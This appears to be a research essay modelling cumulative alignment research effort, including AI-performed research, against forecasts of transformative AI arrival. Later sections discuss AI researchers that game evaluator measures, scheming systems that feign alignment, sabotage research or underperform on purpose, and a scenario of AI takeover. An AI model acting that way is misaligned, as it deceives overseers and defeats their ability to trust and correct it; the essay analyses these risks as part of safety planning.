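A much stricter definition counts only people who work directly on aligning superintelligence, and Nguyen and Barnett (2026), in *PSA*, argue that almost nobody does. The exceptions they list are the Alignment Research Center (a small theory group), a newly announced organisation called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind and some scattered individuals. One commenter replied that a few hundred people do direct alignment work if we include research on current models that could carry over to stronger ones. Nguyen and Barnett accept that such work might help but don't think it clearly belongs in the count.

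A forecaster should use the same definition of a researcher for *D* as for *N*. Someone who estimates *D* as 50,000 researcher-years of work by dedicated specialists, for example, shouldn't compare it with an *N* that includes every academic who has written a paper on robustness.

### How fast the field grows

McAleese fitted an exponential curve to his 2025 data and found that the number of technical researchers had grown by 21% a year, compared with 28% in his 2022 data. Part of the difference comes from how he estimated past headcounts. In 2022 he assumed that each organisation had grown steadily from nothing. In 2025 he used each organisation's present size for every year since its founding, so he counted 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind as far back as 2010. This overstates the size of the early field and understates its growth.

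A simpler method is to compare the two headcounts without using the curves. They rose from 300 to 620 in three years, or about 27% a year, but some of the increase consists of organisations missing from the first count.

The running example's 25% is between these figures. Its 1,000 researcher-years a year is somewhat high, since a field of 620 people growing 21% a year would reach nearly 800 by the end of 2026. Its 5,000 researcher-years of past work is higher still, since multiplying each organisation's size in McAleese's table by its age gives only about 2,900 by 2025. Uncounted academics and company staff could make up the difference. Nobody seems to have repeated the full count in 2026.

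### From headcount to cumulative effort

Let *N*₀ be the effort so far, *n*₀ the current rate of work and *g* the continuous growth rate. After *t* years the field does *n*₀e^(*gt*) researcher-years of work a year. Adding this up from now until *T* gives

*N*(*T*) = *N*₀ + (*n*₀/*g*)(e^(*gT*) − 1)

In the running example, *g* is ln 1.25, or 0.223, the continuous rate that produces 25% growth over a year. So *n*₀/*g* is about 4,480. Over five years the field grows by a factor of 1.25⁵, or 3.05, and cumulative effort reaches 5,000 + 4,480 × 2.05, or about 14,200.

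| Years from now | Researchers at work by then | Cumulative effort | Share of the 20-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,600 | 7,500 | 2% |
| 5 | 3,100 | 14,200 | 4% |
| 10 | 9,300 | 42,300 | 11% |
| 20 | 86,700 | 389,000 | 100% |

The field does half of the projected 389,000 researcher-years of work in the last 3.1 of the twenty years. If transformative AI arrives after ten years instead, 89% of the work never gets done.

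The chance of success falls by less than that. With a log-uniform prior from *x* to *y*, its slope over time is

(*n*/*N*) / ln(*y*/*x*)

where *n* is the current rate of work. So the gain in a year depends on that year's work as a share of all the work so far. At the start of the example the share is 1,000/5,000, or 20%, and dividing by ln 1,000 gives 2.9 percentage points a year. Under steady exponential growth the share settles at *g*, here 22%, and the gain settles at 3.2 points a year. The chance of success is 31% after ten years and 63% after twenty, and would reach 100% after about 31 years, when the total passes 5 million.

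Researchers do far more work in each later year, but the remaining possible values of *D* are also far larger, and the two effects cancel. They wouldn't cancel without growth, since a field that stayed at 1,000 researchers would have a 16% chance of having finished after ten years and only a 23% chance after twenty.

A Pareto prior gives a similar result in a different form. The remaining chance of failure falls by the same fraction each year, approximately α*g*. If α is 0.18, it falls by about 4% a year.

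The formula also provides a quick check on other estimates. If a field has always grown at the same rate, its past work totals *n*₀/*g*. *How hard a problem is alignment* estimates 10,000 researcher-years of past work and 20% annual growth, which implies a current rate of about 1,800 researcher-years a year. This is almost three times McAleese's 620 because it includes many people he left out.

If the true field is twice as big as the example assumes, both now and in the past, and the top of the range for *D* stays at 5 million, the ten-year chance rises from 31% to 34% and the twenty-year chance from 63% to 70%. Halving the growth rate to 12.5% a year has a larger effect, lowering the ten-year chance to 23% and the twenty-year chance to 41%.

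### Researchers are not interchangeable

By the same reasoning, a correction to the raw count has a large effect if it changes how fast useful work grows. If half of all alignment research is useless, and always has been, the growth rate stays the same and the ten-year chance falls only to 28%.

Uneven talent doesn't necessarily make research output grow more slowly than the number of researchers. In 2022 McAleese looked at six months of posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research. About 80 people had written one post, and the curve he fitted gives about 16 people with two posts and six with three. If the field doubles and the new people are as varied as the old ones, it gets twice as many prolific authors and twice as many posts. But post counts don't measure quality, and the most able people may have joined first.

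Price's law gives a more pessimistic projection. Under this rule of thumb, half of a field's output comes from a group as large as the square root of its membership, or 20 people in a field of 400. If progress depended on the size of that group, quadrupling the field would only double its progress. Effective growth would drop from 25% to about 12% a year, and the long-run gain would drop from 3.2 percentage points a year to 1.6.

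Quality also affects how much academic work should count. The forum post *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* listed nine relevant academic results from two decades. It then mentioned two results from the previous year, by the much smaller effective altruism safety community, that seemed more important to one critic. The critic thought this contradicted the post's claims about how productive the two groups were.

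**Training.** AI safety research fellowships will train about 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, several times the number of technical researchers McAleese counted. Most won't be able to do independent research right away, and the field has too few experienced people to supervise them. In a field that grows 25% a year and loses nobody, 36% of the members have been there for less than two years. If newcomers produce nothing in their first two years, the useful workforce is 36% smaller than the headcount but still grows 25% a year. A sudden hiring boom is different because at first it adds mostly beginners and takes experienced researchers' time away from research.

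A commenter on *PSA* thinks theoretical alignment research is in a slump because it is hard to connect to language models. Someone from the Alignment Research Center replied that the center's theory does fit language models, so people disagree about how much of this research has gone stale.

If a fraction δ of the accumulated useful research becomes obsolete each year, the useful stock in a steadily growing field is *n*/(*g* + δ) instead of *n*/*g*. With a δ of 10%, the example's field would have about 3,100 useful researcher-years instead of 4,480. The stock would still grow at 25% a year, because most of the research is too recent to have become obsolete. But if the field stopped growing at 1,000 researchers, the useful stock would approach a limit of *n*/δ, or 10,000 researcher-years, and a problem that needed 20,000 would never be solved.

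### Work that has to happen in order

Adding researchers doesn't always make a field finish sooner. In *A note about differential technological development* (2022), Soares imagines that aligning an AI takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces that can be done in parallel. The other 100 form four chains of 25 years each, which extra people can't shorten. The field in the running example does 1,000 researcher-years of work in one year but would still need 25 years to finish this project.

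Soares uses the example to criticise alignment research that also speeds up AI development. If general AI is 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years leaves too little time to finish alignment research, even if the research that speeds it up also completes all 900 person-years of divisible work.

We can add this to the calculation as a second condition. If *S* is the serial time still needed, the research finishes in time only if

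*D* ≤ *N*(*T*) and *S* ≤ *T*

With an *S* of 12 years, the example's ten-year chance drops from 31% to zero, while its twenty-year chance stays at 63%.

Soares thinks the serial part of alignment research is mostly conceptual. Something like general relativity seems to need a person to spend years alone rebuilding the basic ideas. Fields also tend to form around slightly wrong concepts, which a younger generation then replaces. If alignment needs three such replacements, he doesn't think any number of researchers could complete them in five years. He considers studying the behaviour of existing models much easier to divide, because many people can make observations at once.

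A commenter objected that Soares's examples all come from mathematics and theory, which are unusually hard to divide among many people, while engineering projects divide well. The commenter added that technology has often advanced faster in wartime, when governments put far more people to work on it. The reply was that alignment isn't yet a well-specified engineering problem, but that an enormous number of engineers could help with the rest once somebody works out how to do it in principle.

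The objection still has some force, since people may find out what the hard part is by dividing up the easier work. Most technical safety researchers now do experiments, many of them on language models. If those experiments can lead to a solution, which Soares doubts, the remaining serial time may be short.

He has also argued that talented alignment researchers seldom speed each other up, because each new one tends to start in a new direction. If every direction takes exactly 30 years, a hundred pursued at once still take 30 years. But research times vary. Suppose each direction has the same small chance of succeeding at any moment, with an average wait of 30 years. Then the first success among *n* independent directions comes after 30/*n* years on average, as fast as if everyone had worked together perfectly.

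A projection is too generous if it assumes a research direction could easily succeed in its first week. If each direction needs at least ten years and then has an average wait of 20 more, the first of *n* directions succeeds after 10 + 20/*n* years on average. Adding people to pursue more directions therefore helps a lot at first and then very little, since ten directions cut the average wait from 30 years to 12, and a hundred cut it only to 10.2.

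### How long the growth can last

McAleese's 2022 model predicted 484 technical researchers for 2025, and his new count was 620. The prediction was 22% too low, which is reasonable over three years, especially as he had found more organisations in the meantime. Over twenty years, though, small differences in the growth rate lead to large differences in the projected number of researchers.

| Growth per year | Cumulative effort after 5 years | After 20 years | Researchers at work after 20 years |
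|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13,200 | 210,000 | 38,000 |
| 25% | 14,200 | 389,000 | 87,000 |
| 30% | 15,300 | 726,000 | 190,000 |

The five-year totals are so close that it hardly matters which we use. The twenty-year totals differ by a factor of more than three, and all of them require a field unlike today's. Machine learning as a whole had perhaps 100,000 researchers in 2023. If alignment grew 25% a year, it would have nearly that many in twenty years and about 400,000 in 27, as many people as worked on the Apollo programme.

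The present growth began from a tiny base, and supervisors are already scarce. Funding could also become a limit, since one foundation, Coefficient Giving, probably provides more than half of the philanthropic money for AI safety. One reader of McAleese's analysis thought the curves for 2025 already seemed to be flattening. McAleese attributed this to incomplete data for the year, which left out organisations founded after September.

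Suppose the running example's field grows 25% a year until it has 10,000 researchers, a little over ten years from now, and then stays that size. After twenty years it will have done about 142,000 researcher-years, compared with 389,000 if growth had continued, and its chance of success will be 48% instead of 63%. By then each further year adds about one percentage point to that chance.

Growth could also speed up, for example if an alarming accident led governments to fund a crash programme. The field might then grow several-fold within a few years, although the benefit would be limited at first because new researchers need training and some work has to be done in sequence. The projection is most useful for the next five years or so. Beyond that, the number of human researchers depends on politics and funding that we can only guess at, and AI labour may matter more.

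## Counting research done by AI systems

Human alignment researchers take years to train. Once a company has an AI system that can do alignment research, it can run as many copies as its computers can support, and each copy may work much faster than a person. Within months, those copies could do more alignment research than people have done since the field began.

Most alignment research done by AI systems would come shortly before transformative AI arrives, because an AI that does research as well as the best human experts is close to being transformative AI itself. If AI labour on alignment doubles every six months, half of all the AI labour before that arrival falls in the last six months, and three quarters in the last year.

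OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it now has an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company hopes to have a full automated researcher by March 2028. If it succeeds, and transformative AI arrives two years from now, the earliest date in the running example, the automated researcher will have about nine months to work on alignment. The time could be even shorter. Cotra points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the current acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

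We can add AI labour to the projection like this:

*N*(*T*) = *H*(*T*) + *c* × *A*(*T*)

*H*(*T*) is the human effort by date *T*, as projected in the last section. *A*(*T*) is the number of AI labour-years that go into alignment, where one AI labour-year is a year of working time at human speed. The conversion rate, *c*, is the number of ordinary researcher-years that one AI labour-year is worth.

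### Two months of very fast work

In an online discussion in 2025, an AI safety researcher imagined a company whose AI systems are almost perfectly aligned and better than top human experts at AI research, safety research and philosophy. The researcher guessed that these systems would do about 3 million labour-years of work a year, with each copy running at 50 times human speed, and that the company would spend 20% of that work on aligning future models. Two months of this alignment work would equal about eight years of work by 10,000 people.

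The arithmetic is right, apart from some rounding down. A fifth of 3 million is 600,000 labour-years a year, or 100,000 in two months. A copy that runs at 50 times human speed does a little over eight years of work in two months, so 12,000 copies would produce 100,000 labour-years. The figure of 3 million must already include the speed, because if it were the number of copies, a fifth of them would produce 5 million labour-years in two months.

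In the running example, 100,000 labour-years is twenty times all the work the field has done so far. With 25% growth, human researchers would need almost 14 years to bring their own total to 100,000. The researcher called the error bars very wide, but expected the real amount of AI labour to be larger because the systems would keep improving during those months. High speed also shortens the serial time for work that only requires thinking, but not for experiments that take a set amount of time to run.

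### What an AI labour-year is worth

Suppose transformative AI arrives two years from now, and those 100,000 AI labour-years all come just before it. People will have done about 7,500 researcher-years of work by then, which gives a 6% chance of finishing without help from AI.

| Conversion rate, *c* | AI labour in researcher-years | Total effort | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI labour left out | 0 | 7,500 | 6% |
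| 1/100 | 1,000 | 8,500 | 8% |
| 1/10 | 10,000 | 17,500 | 18% |
| 1 | 100,000 | 107,500 | 44% |
| 10 | 1 million | 1,007,500 | 77% |

Counting AI labour at full value raises the chance from 6% to 44%, while counting it at one hundredth of that value raises the chance to just under 8%. It could also count for more than full value, since the systems in the calculation are better than the best human experts.

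When *c* is uncertain, using its average overstates the chance of finishing. If rates of 1, 1/10 and 1/100 are equally likely, the average rate is 0.37, which gives a 32% chance, but the average of the three chances is only 23%. The chance grows with the logarithm of effort, so the extra labour at the highest rate raises it less than proportionally.

Estimates of how much AI labour speeds up AI development give a rough idea of *c*. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from an AI safety organisation about one of Anthropic's models, guesses that overall AI progress would double if everyone's labour went about five times as fast. According to the post, a model from the AI Futures Project would put the required speedup at around eight times. Anthropic's own estimate implies roughly forty times.

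If five times the labour doubles progress, four extra labour-years achieve as much as one ordinary year of research, so each counts as about a quarter of a researcher-year. The other two figures give about 1/7 and 1/39. Depending on the rate, the running example's chance of finishing in two years is between 10% and 27%.

These guesses are about capabilities research, which needs so much computing power that experiments soon limit what extra labour can add. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* predicts that safety work will gain more from extra labour, relative to computing power, than capabilities work will. That would make *c* higher for alignment. But 100,000 labour-years is nearly 400 times what people would do in the same two months, and the value of each extra labour-year probably falls long before that point.

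Some steps in a research project don't speed up, which limits how much AI can speed up the whole. If a tenth of a project's time goes on such steps, the project can never go more than ten times as fast, however quick the rest becomes. Engineers call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company has already run into this limit, because AI now writes so much code that human review has become a bottleneck.

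Kwa, a researcher at METR, has modelled how much of Anthropic's extra code turns into extra research. One reader of his post worked through a strict version, in which coding takes half of researchers' time and every project needs a fixed amount of other work. Even if coding took no time, researchers who spent their time well would produce at most twice as much code, because they would have only twice as much time for the other work. Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. So either the other work has sped up too, or much of the new code is for things that weren't worth doing before. Anthropic gives examples of the second, such as fixing minor problems that people had put off for years.

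### What AI systems contributed in 2026

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). If people did the other 74% and would have done just as much without Claude, AI labour increased the total by 35%. This is far less than a twentyfold increase, although Claude's share rose very fast in those six months. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that outside evaluators check such figures in future.

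METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports on an 11-week investigation of a related question, how much faster Anthropic's models are improving. Lorica (2026) summarises the results in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR estimated that the models were improving at roughly twice their previous pace on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times if models from other companies are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can't fully check the reasoning.

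On METR's central figures, AI assistance adds 0.8 years of progress to each calendar year. If it did the same for alignment research from now on, people and AI together would reach about 9,500 researcher-years in two years, and the chance of finishing would be 9% instead of 6%. Getting close to 44% requires assuming that much better AI researchers will exist before the deadline.

Staff at Anthropic gave higher estimates of their own productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the company's best model as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that software developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

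In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment closer to alignment, on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's performance on its own and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. A team of AI agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, which cost about $18,000 in computing power.

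If the two people worked 80 hours between them, the agents took ten times as long and got about four times the result, which suggests a *c* of roughly 0.4 per hour of running time. The comparison is crude because the last part of the gap may be the hardest to close and we don't know what the people would have achieved in 800 hours. But the work was cheap enough that, at the same hourly price, 100,000 labour-years of 2,000 hours each would cost around $4.5 billion.

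More importantly, the agents' result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that companies release. Alignment research has to work on those models, so each of the 800 hours could be worth far less than 0.4 of a human hour. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

The evidence is mixed on whether AI models have what researchers call taste, which includes the ability to choose problems well. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked its models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session had ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the human choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. In 127 other moments, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the models did better only about 20% of the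 time.

*When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing evidence is not enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research. It also notes that outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to release. The 2026 figures are better than earlier evidence, but they still come mainly from one company.

### Work that is hard to check

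Nearly all of this evidence is about work with a clear measure of success. The agents that beat 28 experienced researchers at reducing known alignment failures were working towards test scores. AI systems have also done well in mathematics, where a wrong proof contains a mistake that somebody can find.

Carlsmith considers how far this kind of success is likely to carry over to the rest of alignment research. He thinks much of the field resembles ordinary science. Researchers have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean, which is harder than reading a score, but they can make predictions and run more experiments. People have a good record of evaluating such work in physics and biology, so Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that AI systems can take over this part, which he calls empirical alignment research.

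He is more worried about conceptual research, where people can only think about an argument and discuss it. Examples include deciding whether a threat is realistic, or whether an overall plan for building superintelligence is safe. Philosophers and political thinkers have argued about some questions for centuries without agreeing, and alignment researchers already disagree about which work in their field is any good. If an AI produces 500 plausible papers of this kind, people may need years to work out which are right.

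Using a single conversion rate ignores this difference and can overstate the chance of finishing. Suppose half of the work that alignment needs is easy to check and has a *c* of 1, while the other half is conceptual and has a *c* of 1/100. The average rate is about 1/2, which would give a 35% chance of finishing in two years with 100,000 AI labour-years. But the research finishes only when both halves do, and the chance would be about 18% even if all human effort, past and future, went into the conceptual half. Most of the AI labour would be left over after the easy half and would contribute little to the conceptual half.

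Carlsmith gives several reasons why this may be too gloomy. Researchers could use AI labour for empirical work that improves the checking itself, such as testing ways for AI systems to help people find flaws in an argument, or developing tools that show what is happening inside a model. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to make AI reliable at tasks without clear answers, such as product design or business strategy, and the methods could carry over to alignment. Those methods might come too late, however, if AI systems automate capabilities research first.

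He also doubts that the next step, an AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts, needs many conceptual advances. He is cautiously optimistic that large amounts of empirical research would be enough to build one. The conceptual work would remain, but people would have much better help with it.

### Whether people could trust the AI researchers

An AI might be able to do excellent alignment research and still not do it, even if it has no bad intentions. It might have learned to produce work that pleases its evaluators, or to cheat on whatever measure they use. Alignment is also a young field, with few examples of excellent work to train on and few experts to give feedback.

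Scheming is more dangerous. A scheming AI pretends to be aligned while it tries to gain power for its own purposes, so it might sabotage the research or deliberately do it badly. Carlsmith thinks current models are probably not schemers, and that the first AI systems to do this research may not be either if they arrive soon and developers train them in similar ways. If those systems are schemers, people might still get useful work out of them on problems where the checks are strong enough to catch sabotage. Carlsmith considers relying on schemers very dangerous and would want it to be temporary.

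The researcher who gave the 3 million figure estimated a chance of about 40% that such systems would scheme by default. If scheming made all the AI labour worthless and led to disaster, the 44% in the running example would fall to 27%.

In September 2025 the same researcher made a longer calculation, which splits the problem into two parts. The first is whether people can align the earliest AI systems capable enough to take over all safety work. The second is whether those systems, once aligned, could keep their successors aligned as capabilities advance. The calculation assumes that the company spends only 5% of its resources on safety work that it wouldn't already do for commercial reasons.

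For the first part, the researcher supposed that these systems would arrive in late 2030. AI would add little to safety research for three years, then make it 2.5 times as fast for a year and four times as fast in the last year. Safety researchers would therefore make 9.5 years of progress in five. Applying the same speed-ups to the running example raises cumulative effort after five years from about 14,200 researcher-years to 25,700, and the chance of finishing from 15% to 24%. Someone who defines *D* as the work needed for a safe handover would count no other AI labour.

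The researcher then estimated the chance that the handover would go wrong. If the company used its 5% well, there would be about a 15% chance that the systems were scheming and a 20% chance that they were unfit for the job in some other way, such as being unreliable on work that is hard to check. With the priorities that companies seem likely to have, these chances would be 25% and 60%. The researcher put the overall risk at about 25% in the good case and 70% in the realistic one. The 70% is consistent with the inputs, since 75% × 40% gives a 30% chance of success. In the good case, 85% × 80% gives a 68% chance of success, so the risk should be 32%.

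The researcher later added that the 60% was too pessimistic, without giving a replacement. One critic had called it far too high, because companies will need good judgement on hard-to-check questions to develop more capable AI, and so will have to solve much of the same problem anyway. The researcher replied that capabilities research gets clearer feedback. Good feedback is especially hard to get in research on scheming, because a schemer tries to avoid detection. The critic accepted this for research that studies schemers directly, but pointed out that a lot of alignment research doesn't need to study them. If we lower the 60% to 40%, the realistic chance of a good handover rises from 30% to 45%.

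### Whether aligned AI researchers would have enough time

For the second part, the researcher set a requirement to compare with the time available, calling it a "really stupid guess". Under this guess, things go well if more than 100,000 AI systems, working in parallel, each do the equivalent of 20 years of work before AI becomes three standard deviations more capable than those systems. Otherwise, AI takes over.

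At 40 times human speed, 20 years of work takes six months. The researcher thought it 65% likely that AI would improve by three standard deviations in less time than that, which would mean failure. But the AI systems doing the alignment work would also improve. The researcher supposed that they would work about three times as fast after the first standard deviation and ten times as fast after the second, and concluded that the whole improvement only had to take longer than about 0.05 years (just under three weeks). That threshold is about 0.11 years (nearly six weeks) if the speed jumps at each step, and close to the researcher's figure if the speed rises smoothly to 30 times the original by the end. The researcher put the chance of success at maybe 80%, given that the first systems are aligned. One commenter noted that the calculation ignores a likely link between how fast AI improves and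 how much work alignment needs.

Multiplying the two parts gives an overall chance of 24% with realistic priorities, or 54% if the company uses its safety budget well. The researcher didn't multiply them, and thought the real situation was somewhat more hopeful because people could slow AI development or try plans that don't depend on a full handover.

The requirement comes to 2 million labour-years. Another participant in the discussion objected that the researcher had earlier talked about a million AI systems working for 100 years each, which is 100 million labour-years, or 50 times as much. The researcher replied that the earlier figure was an example of a situation so different from today's that a warning about current methods wouldn't apply, while the lower figure was closer to a best guess of the work needed to remove most of the risk. The researcher added that a difference of this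 size was within their margin of error.

The two figures differ by a factor of 50. At 4 million labour-years a year, the rate in this calculation before any improvement, 2 million labour-years take six months and 100 million take 25 years. In the running example, a range spanning a factor of 50 contains 57% of the prior probability for *D*, and 100 million is twenty times the prior's upper limit. The objector, who had thought 100 million unrealistic without a long pause in AI development, found 2 million much less surprising but still disagreed with the estimate.

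The supply of AI labour is just as uncertain. If 5% of a company's AI labour is 4 million labour-years a year, the total is 80 million, but the same researcher's other calculation had a total of 3 million. With 20% of that for alignment, the 2 million labour-years would take more than three years. If the company gave alignment only 5%, it would get 25,000 labour-years of alignment research in two months, and the running example's chance of finishing would fall from 44% to 27%. Carlsmith thinks that slowing down capabilities research would remain extremely important even after people had safe AI researchers, because a company could still fail to give them enough time or computing power.

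Redwood Research's post on deferring to AI systems is more optimistic about this stage. It suggests a chance of more than 90% that AI systems which start out well aligned and competent could manage the risks with only about a month's lead over rival projects and other dangers. They could use part of that month to gain more time, for example by negotiating with competitors. According to the post, the slow part would probably come earlier, when people need at least a few months to work out how to hand over to the AI systems safely. After that, it would make little difference whether the systems worked 20 or 500 times as fast as people.

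## Choosing a distribution for the arrival date

The running example uses four arrival dates with made-up probabilities. Replacing them with a published forecast takes some work, because forecasters often give only a median date or a single probability, and they may be forecasting a different event.

### Which event the forecast is about

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six periods that people call "timelines", including the time until AI takes over AI research, until human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and until everyone is dead. For our purposes, the deadline is the last moment when a solution to alignment would still help, which could come well before AI has transformed the economy.

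In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define two events that the AI Futures Project forecasts. A "superhuman AI researcher" exists when a company would rather have only its AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. A "top-expert-dominating AI" is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. The second is closer to transformative AI, so it makes a better deadline for alignment research.

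Mowshowitz expects a short gap, because a superhuman AI researcher would quickly build better AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that people with long timelines usually dispute that the gap will be short, because they expect delays from work such as collecting data in fields outside AI research. Evidence that AI research is speeding up doesn't address those delays. A forecaster who is unsure about the gap can put a distribution on it too. If a superhuman AI researcher has a 50% chance of arriving in 2027, and the gap is equally likely to be one year or six, there is a 25% chance that the broader AI follows in 2028 and a 25% chance that it follows in 2033.

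### Fitting a curve by hand

The July 2026 Metaculus forecast for the first general AI is easy to use because it includes a range as well as a median. Metaculus ranges normally cover the middle half of a forecast, so this one gives three quantiles (dates by which the event has a given probability): 25% by March 2028, 50% by November 2030 and 75% by October 2036.

Counting from July 2026, these dates are 20, 52 and 123 months away. The second wait is 2.6 times the first, and the third is 2.4 times the second. These ratios are nearly equal, so a lognormal distribution should fit well. The 25% and 75% points of a bell curve are 1.349 standard deviations apart, which gives a standard deviation on the log scale of

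σ = ln(123/20) / 1.349 ≈ 1.35

The chance of arrival within *t* months of July 2026 is then

P(*T* ≤ *t*) = Φ(ln(*t*/52) / 1.35)

where Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard bell curve, which any spreadsheet can calculate. As a check, the formula gives 24% at 20 months and 74% at 123 months, both within about a point of the forecast.

The tails need a separate check, because three quantiles from the middle of a forecast barely constrain them. The curve gives an 8% chance of general AI by March 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave a similar figure in late 2025, 6% for "powerful AI" by early 2027, although the two events differ. The curve also gives a 13% chance of arrival after July 2046 and a 2% chance after 2100. Someone who thinks AI progress could stall for decades might want to put more probability on these late dates.

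A smooth curve can also miss a sudden route to transformative AI. *Timelines ARE relevant to alignment research (timelines 2 of ?)*, a 2022 forum post, predicted that mainstream research would produce general AI in about 10 years, give or take five. It added a 5% chance that some neglected approach would lead to explosive self-improvement within five years, and perhaps 10% for the five years after that. Those numbers were guesses, but adding a separate early chance is better than stretching the whole curve to include it.

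To start the fitted curve in December 2026, we remove its 4% chance for the five months since July, because transformative AI didn't arrive in that time, and scale up the rest. We then assign each stretch of the curve to the nearest date in the running example.

| Arrival, counted from December 2026 | Treated as | Fitted forecast | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 3.5 years | 2 years | 45% | 40% |
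| 3.5 to 7.5 years | 5 years | 21% | 30% |
| 7.5 to 15 years | 10 years | 16% | 20% |
| After 15 years | 20 years | 18% | 10% |

The running example turns out to be fairly close to a real forecast, with less probability on late arrival.

### What forecasters expected in late 2026

The Metaculus forecast predates METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. In response, Lifland and colleagues all forecast in November that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI would arrive before 2028.

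One group used several methods to forecast when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive. A linear extrapolation of recent progress in AI's research taste gives July or September 2027. Extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated gives late 2027, and extrapolating people's reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate of the current speedup, gives a median of February 2027. These results are less independent than they look, because much of the evidence comes from one company.

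In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. Such a large miss is a reason to widen the distribution as well as move it earlier.

Mowshowitz thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less than 50% likely, but would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. Tadepalli considers superintelligence in 2027 unlikely, partly because more computing power for experiments may explain some of Anthropic's acceleration. Croxton (2026) reports in *'I was seriously wrong'* that Sentinel, a forecasting group, has moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

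| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027, if nobody slows down |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028, if nobody slows down |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Sentinel | November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
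| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI | Median November 2030 |

The newest large expert survey is also older than METR's finding. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, covers the eighth round of a panel that includes AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have unusually good records of forecasting world events. This round repeated a question from the first, in summer 2025, about AI's impact on society by 2040. Repeating a question with the same wording shows how the panel's views change.

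### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

Lifland and colleagues' probabilities are conditional: they assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. A Metaculus question asks when something will actually happen, so its forecasters should already have allowed for one. To turn a conditional forecast into an unconditional one, let *s* be the chance of a slowdown:

P(*T* ≤ *t*) = (1 − *s*) × P(*T* ≤ *t* | no slowdown) + *s* × P(*T* ≤ *t* | slowdown)

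The middle of the range for top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 is 50%, assuming no slowdown. If there were a 20% chance (a made-up figure for illustration) of a slowdown that would rule out arrival by then, the unconditional chance would be 80% of 50%, or 40%.

The calculation can use either kind of forecast, as long as we know which it is. A conditional forecast gives the chance of finishing if nobody slows down, which is what we want if we plan to study a pause separately. Multiplying the unconditional 40% by 80% to allow for a pause gives 32%, which counts the same pause twice and makes the outlook seem better than it is. Using the conditional 50% and ignoring the pause makes the outlook seem worse than it is. If a slowdown is more likely when alignment looks hard, the unconditional arrival date also depends on the difficulty of alignment.

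Conditional forecasts are harder to score. If governments pause AI development, nobody will find out when transformative AI would have arrived without the pause. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but lists conditional forecasts among the skills they have yet to demonstrate.

### Combining several forecasts

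Once two forecasts describe roughly the same event and treat slowdowns the same way, we can combine them by averaging their probabilities for each date. The fitted Metaculus curve gives an 18% chance of arrival by the end of 2027, counted from December 2026. The adjusted AI Futures Project forecast gives 40%, so the average with equal weights is 29%. The average is 24% if Metaculus gets three times the weight of the other forecast, and 35% if the AI Futures Project does.

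Averaging forecasters' dates can give a badly misleading deadline. Suppose one forecaster is sure of arrival in 2 years and another is sure of 20. The average is 11 years, which both consider impossible. If alignment research in the running example also needs at least 12 years of serial time, it has no chance of finishing within 11 years. Averaging the forecasters' probabilities instead gives each deadline a 50% chance, and the chance of finishing is then about 32%.

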